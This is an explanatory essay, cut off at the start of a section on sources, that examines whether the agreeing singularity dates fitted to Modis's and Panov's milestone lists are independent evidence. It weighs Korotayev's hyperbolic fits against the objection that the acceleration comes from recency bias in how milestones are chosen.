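# Are agreeing singularity dates from different lists of milestones independent evidence?

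## How a list of past events yields a singularity date

A singularity date is the year in which a mathematical curve of accelerating change reaches infinity. The idea has a following in big history, a field that treats the cosmos, life and humanity as one continuous subject. Several authors in or near that field have listed the major turning points of the past, from the first stars or the first cells to the internet. They noticed that the gaps between the turning points shrink from billions of years to a few decades, and some calculated when the gaps would reach zero. Two such lists, compiled by different people in different countries, have led to the dates 2029 and 2027.

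A singularity date is the date at which a formula breaks down. It is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where a quantity stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. In popular writing, the word usually means an upheaval that technology brings about, such as the merging of people and machines. A formula can break down without anything remarkable happening in the world that year.

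### Two lists and four people

A milestone is a dated event that the compiler of a list counts as a major turning point. An interval is the number of years from one milestone to the next in the same list.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, pooled the events from thirteen lists and used clusters of dates to identify 28 "canonical" milestones. They include the origin of the Milky Way (10 billion years before 2000), the first multicellular life (1 billion), the invention of agriculture (11,000), the Industrial Revolution (225), and the internet together with the sequencing of the human genome (5).

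Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist and futurist, charted these milestones in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, omitting the Big Bang, which left 27. Kurzweil also gives the date 2029, for when he expects human-level artificial intelligence. He reached that date in 1999 from a forecast of computing speed, as Orf recounts in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026), not from the chart.

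The other list comes from Alexander Panov, a physicist at the Skobeltsyn Institute of Nuclear Physics of Moscow State University, who compiled it to estimate how long chemistry had taken to produce life. *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005) lists nineteen "biospheric revolutions", including the origin of life (4 billion years ago), the end of the dinosaurs and the rise of the mammals (66 million years ago), the Neolithic revolution (12,000 to 9,000 years ago), the industrial revolution of steam and electricity (1830) and the information revolution (1950).

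Andrey Korotayev, a professor at HSE University in Moscow, fitted the same curve to both lists. HSE University's *Professor Andrey Korotayev Turns 65!* calls him a pioneer of cliodynamics, which combines history with mathematics and large-scale sociology.

Modis and Panov had different reasons for studying the gaps between events. Modis reasoned that a milestone is important if it adds a lot of complexity, or if a long time passes before the next one. He therefore set importance equal to the complexity added multiplied by the interval that follows. If all the milestones on a list are about equally important, a short interval implies a large jump in complexity. Panov thought of the events as phase transitions, abrupt reorganisations of the biosphere, in which he included civilisation, and looked at how the phases between them get shorter. He granted that no exact method exists for choosing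 the transitions and offered his list as a hypothesis. Both approaches reduce a long and varied history to a list of dates, and all the later steps are arithmetic on those dates.

### An ideal shrinking sequence

If five events happened in 1200, 1600, 1800, 1900 and 1950, the intervals between them are 400, 200, 100 and 50 years, each half as long as the one before. Continuing the pattern gives intervals of 25 years, 12.5, 6.25 and so on without end. These infinitely many intervals add up to exactly 50 years, so all the later events fall between 1950 and 2000. Someone who knows only the five dates can therefore work out that the pattern has a limit at 2000, and that the events fall 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before it.

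The same arithmetic applies to Modis's data. One of the two curves he tried on the canonical milestones makes the intervals shrink by a factor of about 2.13 at each step. The next milestone would arrive after 13.4 years, the one after it 6.3 years later, and the following two after another 3.0 and 1.4 years. All future milestones would arrive in less than 26 years, and people alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that can ever take place. Modis thought this absurd. He preferred a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. It also fitted somewhat better and put the fastest growth of complexity around 1990.

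Panov wrote the ideal sequence as a formula:

t_n = t* − T/α^n

Here n is the number of the event, counting from zero, and t_n is its date. The singularity date, t*, is the year at which the intervals shrink to zero. T is the time from event 0 to t*. Each interval is the previous one divided by α, the reduction factor. In the example, T is 800, α is 2 and t* is 2000, so event 3 falls in 2000 − 800/8 = 1900. The reduction factor has to be larger than 1, because with equal intervals the sequence would go on for ever.

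No real list halves so neatly, and the analyst doesn't know t* in advance, so they try different values. Suppose the dates are 1200, 1600, 1800, 1900 and 1950, and the analyst guesses that t* is 2050. The distances from the events to t* are then 850, 450, 250, 150 and 100 years, and the ratio of each distance to the next falls steadily from 1.9 to 1.5. With a guess of 1975, the distances are 775, 375, 175, 75 and 25 years, and the ratio climbs from 2.1 to 3. The ratio is constant, at 2, only with a guess of 2000. Fitting a real list means finding the t* that brings the ratios closest to constant. The more the events scatter around the pattern, the less precisely the fit determines t*.

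Panov did this by taking the logarithm of both sides of his formula, which gives lg(t* − t_n) = lg T − n lg α. If the logarithm of the time from each event to t* is plotted against the event's number, the points should fall on a straight line that drops by lg α at every step. His best fit gave a reduction factor α of 2.67 ± 0.15 and a singularity date t* of 2004 ± 15 years.

### From intervals to a hyperbola

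Korotayev's curve describes the same kind of sequence in terms of speed. Dividing one year by the number of years to the next milestone gives a rate, y, in milestones per year. An interval of 400 years corresponds to 1/400 of a milestone per year. Writing x for the distance from a milestone to the limit, the example looks like this:

| Years before the limit (x) | Interval to the next event | Events per year (y) | y × x |
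|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 1/400 | 2 |
| 400 | 200 | 1/200 | 2 |
| 200 | 100 | 1/100 | 2 |
| 100 | 50 | 1/50 | 2 |

The event 50 years before the limit has no row because no later event closes its interval. (Panov's Russian list has a further entry, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, and Korotayev used it only to give the 1950 milestone an interval.)

The constant in the last column is no accident of the numbers. In an ideal sequence, an event at distance x from the limit has its successor at distance x/α. The interval between them is x − x/α, or x(1 − 1/α). The rate is one divided by that interval:

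y = 1 / [x(1 − 1/α)] = C/x, where C = α/(α − 1)

With α = 2, C is 2, as in the table. Since x is the same thing as t* − t, the rate at date t is C/(t* − t). A curve of this shape is a hyperbola. Korotayev fitted a slightly more general version, the hyperbolic fit:

y = C/(t* − t)^β

The exponent β is exactly 1 in the ideal case, but the fit allows other values. The fit sets C, β and t* to the values that best match the list.

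The coarseness of the list affects C but does not necessarily affect t*. Removing every second event in the example leaves events 800, 200 and 50 years before the limit. The reduction factor is now 4 and C falls to 4/3, but the limit is still 2000. So a list of 27 milestones and a list of 19 can in principle yield the same singularity date even if one compiler included turning points that the other omitted.

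Korotayev's slides, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2022), give the fitted curves as y = 2.054/x^1.003 for the Modis list and y = 1.886/x^1.01 for the Panov list. Both exponents are very near 1, but the constants are harder to interpret. Putting 1.886 into the formula for C implies a reduction factor of about 2.1, well below the 2.67 that Panov found. The exponent accounts for most of this gap. With an exponent of 1.01 instead of 1, the product of rate and distance falls from about 1.81 at a distance of 77 years to 1.51 at 4 billion years. Those products correspond to reduction factors between roughly 2.2 and 3.0, a range that includes Panov's figure.

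Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, treats the running count of milestones as a smooth curve and derives a second formula, C = 1/ln α, which gives 1.44 for α = 2, where the first formula gives 2. Both formulas describe the same sequence, but the table assigns each interval's average rate to the date the interval begins, when the rate on the smooth curve is still below that average, which inflates C. Korotayev notes that using dates from the middle of each interval gives a C closer to 1 than to 2.

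### Straight lines, exponentials and hyperbolas

Charts of these lists nearly always have logarithmic axes. On such an axis every factor of ten takes up the same length, so the step from 10 to 100 years is as wide as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. Without this device, all of human history would vanish into the edge of the page. Taking logarithms of the hyperbolic fit gives

log y = log C − β log x

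which is the equation of a straight line with slope −β. When β is 1, moving ten times further from the singularity makes the rate ten times lower. Korotayev illustrates this with a rounded version of his curve for the Modis list. Two hundred years before the singularity the pace is about one milestone per century, 2,000 years before it one per millennium, and 2 billion years before it one per billion years.

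Logarithmic axes also make errors look small. Panov judged that any of his dates could safely move by up to 30% of its distance from the present. For an event a billion years ago, that is 300 million years, but the point on the chart moves only a little more than a tenth of the distance between one power of ten and the next.

A hyperbola is easy to mistake for an exponential, and Kurzweil called the acceleration in his chart exponential. An exponential grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If the pace of change doubled each century, it would be about a thousand times faster after ten centuries and a million times faster after twenty, but it would never become infinite, so there would be no singularity. In a hyperbola, the doublings come faster and faster. The rate in the worked example doubles after 400 years, then after another 200, then after another 100, and infinitely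 many doublings fit in before the year 2000.

In exponential growth, the speed-up is proportional to the current rate, so doubling the rate doubles the speed-up. In hyperbolic growth with β = 1, the speed-up is y²/C, so doubling the rate quadruples the speed-up. On a graph with ordinary years on the horizontal axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, an exponential is a straight line and a hyperbola bends upwards. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the hyperbola is straight and the exponential bends. Korotayev drew both curves through the Modis list, and the hyperbola fit the points far better.

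Modis called the steep curve he rejected an exponential, even though it had a limit. He could do so because he plotted complexity against the number of the milestone (first, second, third) rather than its date. After n steps of an ideal sequence, the rate has grown by a factor of α^n and the time left before the limit has shrunk by the same factor, so an exponential in the count of events is a hyperbola in years.

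### The agreement, and what it would take to count it twice

Korotayev chose t* for each list by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. This gave 2029 for the Modis list and 2027 for the Panov list. He takes the match as a sign that the evolution of complexity on Earth has followed a simple law for billions of years. Korotayev and LePoire repeat the point in *The Singularity in Big History* and describe Panov's analysis as independent. In their view, the date marks an inflection point after which the pace of global evolution begins to slow, so they don't expect it to become infinite or nearly so. The agreement is supposed to support the law, which could stop holding even after four billion years.

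A two-year difference is small compared with the age of life on Earth, but how much the agreement proves depends on whether the two lists are independent. Suppose two witnesses tell the police that a lorry went through a crossroads at about half past two. If they stood on different corners and looked at their own watches, the second statement adds a good deal to the first. It adds nothing if the second witness heard the first and repeated the time, or if both took it from the same news bulletin. They could also agree and both be wrong without either copying the other, if each had looked at the same church clock and it was running twenty minutes slow.

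Two lists of milestones can yield similar singularity dates without being independent evidence. One compiler might have seen the other's list, though Korotayev reports from personal communication with both men that neither knew of the other's work at the time. Both might have taken events or dates from the same earlier chronology, textbook or encyclopedia. They might also share a habit, such as ending the list at their own present, or the agreement might come from the fitting procedure, which was Korotayev's in both cases. The compilers' testimony helps establish whether one copied the other, but not whether any list that thins out into the past and stops around 2000 would produce a singularity date a few decades later.

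## The case that the agreeing dates confirm one another

Korotayev at first doubted both lists. He had many objections to how Modis and Panov had chosen, described and dated their milestones, and he expected most historians to share them. He began to take the lists seriously only when he fitted the same equation to both and got almost the same curve.

The argument that changed Korotayev's mind doesn't depend on either list being good. Suppose that choosing milestones is largely a matter of taste. Two men with different tastes and different sources should then produce lists that follow different curves, or no curve at all. If their lists follow the same curve anyway, the natural explanation is that both men were looking at the same history, which really did speed up in that way. The argument requires that the two men worked separately, and Korotayev went to some trouble to show that they did.

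### One equation, two lists

Kurzweil had published two versions of his chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Korotayev found one slightly more convincing but used the other, which was based on Modis's dates, because Modis had published all of them and the source of the first version remained unclear. Where Panov gave a range, such as 25 to 20 million years ago for the spread of the apes, Korotayev used the midpoint. He converted the intervals into rates before fitting the hyperbola, a step he took from Panov.

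The curve for the Modis list reaches its limit in 2029 and has an R² of 0.9989, while the curve for the Panov list reaches its limit in 2027 and has an R² of 0.9991. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so a value of 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the curve.

The fits are easier to judge in years. The table converts both curves back into intervals and includes the worst miss in each list.

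| Milestone | List | Years to the next milestone | Years according to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Modis | 2 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Origin of life | Panov | 2.5 billion | 2.6 billion |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | Modis | 71 million | 108 million |
| End of the dinosaurs | Panov | 43.5 million | 42 million |
| Fire, *Homo erectus* | Panov | 250,000 | 390,000 |
| Industrial Revolution | Modis | 125 | 126 |
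| Steam and electricity | Panov | 115 | 107 |
| Transistor, structure of DNA | Modis | 45 | 39 |
| Information revolution | Panov | 41 | 43 |

The curve typically misses an interval by about a fifth of its length, and in the two worst cases it gives an interval more than one and a half times the actual length. R² is still almost 1 because the regression uses logarithms. The longest interval in the Modis list is more than a hundred million times the shortest, and against that range a 50% miss barely lowers R². Even so, it is striking that, for both lists, one short formula gives a wait of two or three billion years after the origin of life and about 40 years after 1950.

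Korotayev had expected the two curves to look alike, since his earlier work had found hyperbolic growth in both biological and social evolution, but he had not expected them to be "SO SIMILAR" (his capitals). The exponents impressed him more than the two-year gap between the dates, because a β so close to 1 reduces the law to the simple form C/(t* − t). But the matching exponents show only that the intervals in both lists shrink fairly steadily, and C depends largely on how finely a compiler divides history. The remaining parameter, t*, depends disproportionately on the last few events in each list.

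### Geneva and Moscow

Modis worked in Geneva and published his list in 2002. Panov presented his at an astronomy seminar in Moscow in November 2003 and did not read Modis's article until March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him.

Korotayev compared Modis's and Panov's bibliographies and found no source in common. Modis's sources were all in English, including one translated from French. Of Panov's 30 sources, 18 were by Russian scientists writing in Russian, nine were Western works in Russian translation and three were in English.

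That holds for the Russian version of Panov's article. The English version, published the same year, adds nine references, including four articles in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used. Some dates differ slightly between the two versions. For example, the Russian version dates the Cambrian explosion to between 590 and 510 million years ago, and the English version to 570 million. Korotayev thought the added sources might have affected the dates, so he fitted the Russian list. This was sensible, but separate bibliographies only rule out a source that both men cited. Modis's sources and Panov's could still have taken their dates from the same earlier research.

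Korotayev also points out how different the lists look. Kurzweil's version of the Modis list has 27 milestones and Panov's has 20, counting the 1991 entry. Only the origin of life has the same name and date in both. Both lists have a milestone in 1950, but Modis's combines the transistor, the structure of DNA, nuclear energy and the Cold War, while Panov's is the information revolution. Both include the Cambrian explosion, but date it about 120 million years apart. The match is worst between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven. Korotayev considers the match in that period so weak that the two series "look as really independent".

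The names differ more than the dates do. Each of Panov's seven milestones from that period has a counterpart in the Modis list whose date is within 30% of it:

| Panov list | Years ago | Nearest in the Modis list | Years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the reptiles | 235 million | First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million |
| End of the dinosaurs | 66 million | Mass extinction, first primates | 54.6 million |
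| Spread of the apes | 22.5 million | First hominids | 28.5 million |
| Hominids separate from apes | 4.4 million | Humans and chimpanzees diverge | 5.1 million |
| First stone tools | 1.8 million | First stone tools | 2.2 million |
| Fire, *Homo erectus* | 650,000 | Emergence of *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 |
| Standardised stone tools | 400,000 | Domestication of fire | 325,000 |

The three Modis milestones left over are the first flowering plants, the first orangutan and the differentiation of human DNA types. The Modis milestones in this stretch are on average only a little more than a factor of two apart, so any date would fall fairly near one of them, and the table is no evidence of copying. But the fit uses only the dates, so the curve is the same whether a compiler puts fire or *Homo sapiens* at around 600,000 years ago. The mismatch in names therefore supports the argument less than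 Korotayev suggests.

He adds that neither compiler had tried to fit his equation, which would mean neither could have picked events to suit it. This is true of the equation but less clearly of the pattern. Panov described his own list as a sequence whose intervals shrink by a constant factor, which is the same pattern in another notation. Modis assumed from the outset that a single law had governed all of cosmic history, an idea he had when he first looked at an early compilation of milestones.

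### The claim since 2018

Korotayev still maintains the claim of independence. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev 2024) repeats it almost word for word, along with the account of his early doubts. The following year, he and his frequent co-author Leonid Grinin reprinted the re-analysis in *History & Mathematics* (Grinin and Korotayev 2025), with the same comparison of bibliographies and the same note about the *Britannica*.

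The evidence that Modis and Panov worked independently has not changed since 2018. It consists of their own statements, their bibliographies and the look of their lists. The 2024 article adds a mirror-image law for the first few billion years after the Big Bang, when the rate of change fell in proportion to the time elapsed. In the 2025 version, Korotayev compares Panov's list with the growth of world population, which raises its own questions about independence. A proper test of independence would trace each date back through the sources it came from.

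One newer result agrees less well. Panov, LePoire and colleagues, in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, report on a list of purely technological transitions over the past 40,000 years. Grinin, Korotayev and a third author fitted the same kind of hyperbola to it and got an R² of 0.99, but with a singularity date in the early 22nd century, at least 70 years after the other two. This partly helps the case, because it shows that the equation doesn't produce a date in the 2020s for every list. But it also shows that people who disagree about which milestones to include can each get a very good fit and still arrive at dates generations apart.

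Korotayev and LePoire acknowledge that contributors to the 2020 book they edited on the subject disagreed about whether there is a law to find. Some expected a technological singularity, some saw growth that levels off, and some saw no pattern.

### Wider claims of convergence

Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian psychologist and big historian, went further than Korotayev. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) wrote that Panov, Kurzweil and the Australian economist Graeme Snooks had independently compared the intervals between turning points, using different sources and different mathematics. He said all three had found the same regular acceleration and, by extending the curve, had arrived at a singularity around the middle of the 21st century. Korotayev disputes that all three calculated a date.

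Nazaretyan used this convergence to argue that outside shocks could not explain the great transitions. Asteroids, eruptions and changes of climate come at irregular times, he argued, whereas the transitions had followed one another "as if there were a schedule". He concluded that the cause had to be crises building up inside the biosphere, and later inside society. Since evolution cannot keep speeding up without limit, he also expected a transition this century as momentous as the origin of life. It might end in decline towards a lifeless planet, in a standstill that would eventually give way to collapse, or in a civilisation able to act on a cosmic scale.

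The schedule is looser than this suggests. Panov's list puts 169 million years between the rise of the reptiles and the end of the dinosaurs, while the fitted curve puts 151 million. The asteroid could have struck many millions of years earlier or later without ruling out a good fit.

Modis had argued from agreement between lists well before Korotayev did. His first attempt used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. He then collected his thirteen source lists, plotted them together and concluded that they "corroborate each other". He also counted a list by the American engineer Richard Coren as independent corroboration, although he called the agreement fortuitous, and it would not be corroboration if he meant that it was accidental.

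### What the holders conclude from the match

Korotayev infers from the match a law that describes the past, and he doesn't expect technology to advance suddenly by orders of magnitude around 2029. Big historians call the great transitions of the past thresholds and number them, and some have used singularity dates to predict the ninth. Korotayev sees no grounds for such a prediction in his fits or in Panov's.

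He interprets the date as a turning point by analogy with world population, which followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s and then grew more slowly than the curve, decades before the curve's own singularity date. He thinks the pace of evolution has also been slowing for some decades, and cites research on slowing economic growth and scientific progress. Panov later studied the same slowdown. LePoire, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, attributes it to more expensive energy, limited resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics, and the need to spend more on protecting the environment. Panov and colleagues argue more generally that evolution cannot reach infinite speed, so it must change its mode as it nears the singular point. They add that the world may already be inside a drawn-out "zone of singularity".

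The lists stop too early to settle this. In both, the interval that begins in 1950 is still close to the curve. The steep curve that Modis rejected in 2002 predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he reports in an update that none appeared. Korotayev's curve for the same list would have put the next milestone after the internet in about 2012. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and does not expect the next one until around 2050 to 2052. All this is consistent with a slowdown, but Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone.

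If the date marks a gradual turn, nothing in particular has to happen in 2027 or 2029, and a few uneventful years would not count against the law. But later events can't easily confirm the law either, so the case for it depends more on the agreement between the lists.

Korotayev writes in a note that he "would not take too seriously such astonishingly similar values" as these two dates and the date from world population, and that there is a large element of coincidence in them. He kept the note in the 2024 and 2025 versions, yet in the same articles he presents the nearly identical dates as part of the evidence for a law. He can hold both positions if the evidence is the rough agreement and the closeness to within two years is luck. We would then only need to explain why two lists that stop in the 1990s give curves that reach a singularity within about four decades of their last entries.

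## The case that the agreement comes from looking back from the present

Sceptics say the dates match because Modis and Panov both drew up their lists shortly after 2000. People see the recent past in more detail than the remote past, so the events they list crowd together towards their own time, whatever the true pace of history. Two people who compile such lists within a few years of each other will then get similar singularity dates, even if they share no sources and have never heard of each other. The two witnesses in the earlier example agreed for a similar reason, since both relied on the same slow church clock.

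### Inventions a week apart

The objection began with a complaint by Kevin Drum, an American political blogger, about a chart of milestones in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Drum agreed with most of the book, including its forecast of intelligent machines, but noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. They plainly weren't, and Kurzweil himself expected the singularity to be another 40 years away.

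Drum's result follows from the way the chart measures time. The horizontal axis gives years before the present on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis gives the years to the next event. Along the line, the interval after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the time from that event to the present. If an event happened a thousand years ago, the next came some centuries later, and if one happened a month ago, the next would come within weeks. The intervals shrink to zero at the present, so extending the line to the edge of the chart puts the singularity on whatever day the chart is drawn.

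Korotayev's fit avoids this because it measures time from t*, which can lie in the future. His curve for the Modis list gives a rate of about one milestone every 12 years in 2005. The starting point of the count hardly matters for the older milestones. Moving it from 2005 to 2029 changes the distance to the invention of agriculture by about 0.2%, too little to see on the chart.

Kurzweil replied by email, and Drum added the reply to his post. Kurzweil wrote that you can't extend a log-log plot, because its logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future. He wrote that you can extend a trend line only on a chart with a linear time axis, and only after checking that the growth won't reach a limit. He had included the log-log chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

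### Franklin's chart

The American technology writer Kevin Kelly generalized Drum's complaint in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), calling the singularity a mirage that moves along with us. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument applies to any observer in 1800. Kelly said the same would have happened when the first cities appeared or when radio was invented, and that it will happen again in 3006.

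Kelly thought ordinary axes produce the same illusion, and he later added drawings by Philip Winston to show it. Suppose something doubles every ten years and a chart covers the century up to today. Today's value fills the full height of the chart, while the value from 50 years ago reaches only 1/32 of it and looks almost flat. The curve seems to shoot upwards just as it reaches the present. On a chart that continues for another 50 years, with the vertical scale shrunk to fit, today's value reaches only 1/32 of the height and the steep part is at the new end. Winston's last drawing uses a logarithmic vertical scale, on which the curve is a straight line with no steep part.

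Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. By "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past, rather than a point where anything becomes infinite. He added that smooth growth can still transform the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million, and the consequences were far greater although the curve looked identical. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that his charts of milestones show only that there has been acceleration.

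Kurzweil's own forecast rests on trends in computing, so these replies leave it intact. But they also imply that the milestones can't give a singularity date, because if the acceleration is exponential, as Kurzweil says, there is no t* to find. Kurzweil's 2029 therefore doesn't support Korotayev's 2029. Nor can Kurzweil be cited as further evidence for the milestone dates, which is how Nazaretyan cited him in claiming convergence.

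Kurzweil's ban is too strict mathematically, though. A time axis that counts back from the present ends there, but the formula for a hyperbola can be extended past the present. Korotayev can justifiably calculate the limit if he has good reason to think that the intervals follow a hyperbola and that the lists capture the real pace of history.

### A rule for remembering

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a converging sequence of milestones in the history of computing and also gave a reason to distrust it. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage conceived a program-controlled computer about two centuries later. Kurt Gödel and Konrad Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing a century after that, and the World Wide Web followed after another 50 years, in 1990. If the intervals keep halving, the next breakthrough comes in 2015 and the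 sequence converges on 2040. In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber called this a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking".

Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, extended the pattern to the whole of human history. He took 2040 as the limit and counted back from it in lifetimes of 80 years:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the developments he places there |
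|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Sumer and Egypt, writing |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Guns, the Renaissance, printing in Europe, the Reformation |
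| 4 | 1720 | The Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Cheap electricity, combustion engines, modern chemistry |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10%, but most entries combine several developments, and some of those are off by more. The Reformation, for example, began in 1517, which is 523 years before 2040 rather than the table's 640, an error of 18%. He also set the limit at 2040 before matching the events to it, so the table does not measure the limit.

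Schmidhuber then says that he may be noticing the patterns that suit him, since he was born in 1963, would like to witness the limit and cannot expect to live long past 2040. He suspects that Kurzweil's historians have a similar bias, because all of them are our contemporaries. He imagines a historian in 1525 who lists European printing (about 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concludes that history will converge around 1540. Any three dates give a limit if the second gap is shorter than the first, so the example shows only that somebody could have made such a forecast in 1525.

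His proposed explanation is that people may give the same amount of space, in memory and in history books, to each stretch of the past, even though each stretch is twice as long as the one after it.

Suppose a historian writing in 2000 applies the rule to a history that never speeds up, with one notable event every year. One chapter covers the period from 50 to 100 years ago, the next covers 100 to 200 years ago, the next 200 to 400, and so on back to 12,800. Each chapter has room for one milestone. For the most recent chapter, the historian picks one event out of 50. For the oldest, one milestone has to represent 6,400 events, so the historian drops nearly all of them or merges them under a heading such as "the beginnings of agriculture". If each milestone sits in the middle of its period, the milestones fall 75, 150, 300 and 600 years before 2000, and so on back to 9,600. The intervals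 between them halve at every step towards the present and shrink to zero in 2000, so the steady history appears to accelerate.

The rule also produces Korotayev's hyperbola. If there is one event for every doubling of the distance from the present, the number of events per year is inversely proportional to that distance, which gives an exponent of exactly 1 and a t* in the year of writing. So the exponents that impressed Korotayev could arise without any law of history.

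Schmidhuber repeated both the sequence and his doubt about it in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), and in the abstract of Schmidhuber (2012) he still asks whether the pattern is a by-product of memory. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he gives a longer sequence that begins with the Big Bang and divides the time to 2040 by four at each step. Its milestones include the origin of life (3.5 billion years ago), the first mammals (220 million), the first stone tools (3.5 million) and the industrial revolution (200). He says he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, but only quarters seemed to work. He therefore searched for a ratio that fits, and he still advises readers to take the result "with a grain of salt".

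The two sequences don't quite agree. The beginning of agriculture falls 10,240 years before 2040 in the first and about 13,000 years before in the second. A 10% error in each figure would not explain the difference.

### What people remember

Psychologists have found that people strongly favor recent events when they recall world history. Liu and colleagues (2009) revisit an earlier survey in which people from six Asian and six Western samples nominated historical events and figures. More than two thirds of the nominations came from the past 100 years, with the Second World War and Hitler the most frequent. This skew toward the recent past is stronger than Schmidhuber's rule requires. If people gave equal space to each doubling of age between 5 and 5,000 years ago, the past century would get a little over 40% of the nominations.

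A compiler's purpose can have the same effect. For *A dataset for connecting similar past and present causalities*, researchers collected at most 50 events per century from Wikipedia's pages for the years 1 to 1999, and checked which ones could help people think about present-day social problems. The number of events per century in the finished dataset still rises towards the present, and the researchers conclude that more recent events are more useful for this purpose. Modis and Panov had other purposes, but anyone who picks out the steps that led to the modern world also applies a present-day test of importance.

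This evidence covers only a small part of what the sceptics need to explain. The people surveyed mostly named wars and political events, which are rare in the milestone lists. For most of the four billion years that the curves cover, their shape depends on how finely geologists and biologists divide the past, such as whether the Cambrian explosion gets one entry or three. None of these studies measured that.

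People also tend to favor events from their youth, not just the latest ones. Rubin, Rahhal and Poon (1998), in *Things learned in early adulthood are remembered best*, reviewed evidence that older adults place the most important world events in the years when they were between 10 and 30. People expect this pattern too, according to a study by the psychologists Koppel and Berntsen reported in The New Republic. They asked how old a person is likely to be at the most important public event of their lifetime. The answers were concentrated in youth, and with one wording, about 80% chose an age between 11 and 30.

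Schmidhuber's longer sequence may contain an example. Its entry for about 1990 includes the World Wide Web, the end of the Cold War, and work his own group did in Munich in 1990 and 1991, when he was in his late twenties.

### A fixed limit or a moving one

Kelly's argument is correct for an exponential, because moving along the curve changes only the scale, so no date on it is special. An upheaval is still possible. When Kelly republished the essay in 2026, a reader objected that a smooth curve can lead to a phase transition, in which the rules change abruptly. Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two ideas and that such a transition could come any day.

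Kelly was wrong, however, to write that any log-log graph will show a singularity at the present. The intervals between evenly spaced events would form a horizontal line that never approached zero, and an exponential would produce a curve. Only a hyperbola whose limit is the present produces a line that falls toward zero and stays straight up to the edge of the graph.

A true hyperbola looks different to observers at different dates, because its limit is fixed while they move towards it. In the ideal sequence of 1200, 1600, 1800, 1900 and 1950, an observer in 1800 can work out from the first two gaps, 400 and 200 years, that the limit is 2000. An observer in 1900 gets the same answer. Real dates are irregular, so early estimates would be much rougher, but they should scatter around the true limit rather than get later as the observer's own date does.

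The law and the memory rule therefore predict different convergence dates for Franklin's chart. On Korotayev's curve for the Modis list, milestones in 1800 were arriving about 113 years apart and the limit was 229 years away. A good list compiled in 1800 should point roughly to the 21st century if the law is real, but should converge around 1800 if the acceleration comes from looking back.

Running this test by cutting a modern list off at 1800 and fitting the rest would show how much the date depends on the latest events, but a stable date would not refute Schmidhuber. The imaginary historian of 2000 chose every milestone by its distance from 2000, so the milestones 300, 600 and 1,200 years before 2000 still converge on 2000 after we delete the last two centuries. The bias also makes milestones converge on a fixed year, the one in which the compiler worked.

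Defenders of the law could tell the two explanations apart by using lists that people drew up in other centuries, though these could cover only human history, since nobody in 1800 knew about the Cambrian explosion. They could also choose milestones by a rule that ignores how long ago they happened, and show that the same curve appears. The match between the Modis and Panov lists can't settle the matter, because under either explanation we would expect two men working within a few years of each other to get similar dates.

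The sceptics have to show that the memory rule extends to the deep past, where the evidence for events comes from rocks and fossils rather than anyone's recollection. They also have to explain why the dates lie in the future, since the simplest form of the rule puts the limit in the year of writing. Panov's own fit agrees closely with that, putting the limit in 2004, but Korotayev's limits fall more than 20 years after the two men finished their lists.

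Compilers may be cautious about recent events, whose long-term significance is harder to judge, as Schmidhuber remarks. They may also favour events from their youth. Either habit would leave fewer milestones in the last few decades of a list, which would lengthen the final intervals and push the fitted limit past the compiler's present. Whether it could push the limit 25 years ahead depends on how strongly a few recent milestones affect the fit.

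## Where the events and dates in each list came from

Modis and Panov took their events and dates from upstream sources, meaning the earlier chronologies, textbooks and encyclopedias behind a list. Korotayev found no source that appears in both bibliographies, but a bibliography doesn't show how much of a list rests on each source, or whether the sources copied from one another. Readers can check both because Modis printed his thirteen source lists in an appendix to the 2002 article, and the English version of Panov's article gives a reference for every event.

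### The thirteen lists behind Modis's milestones

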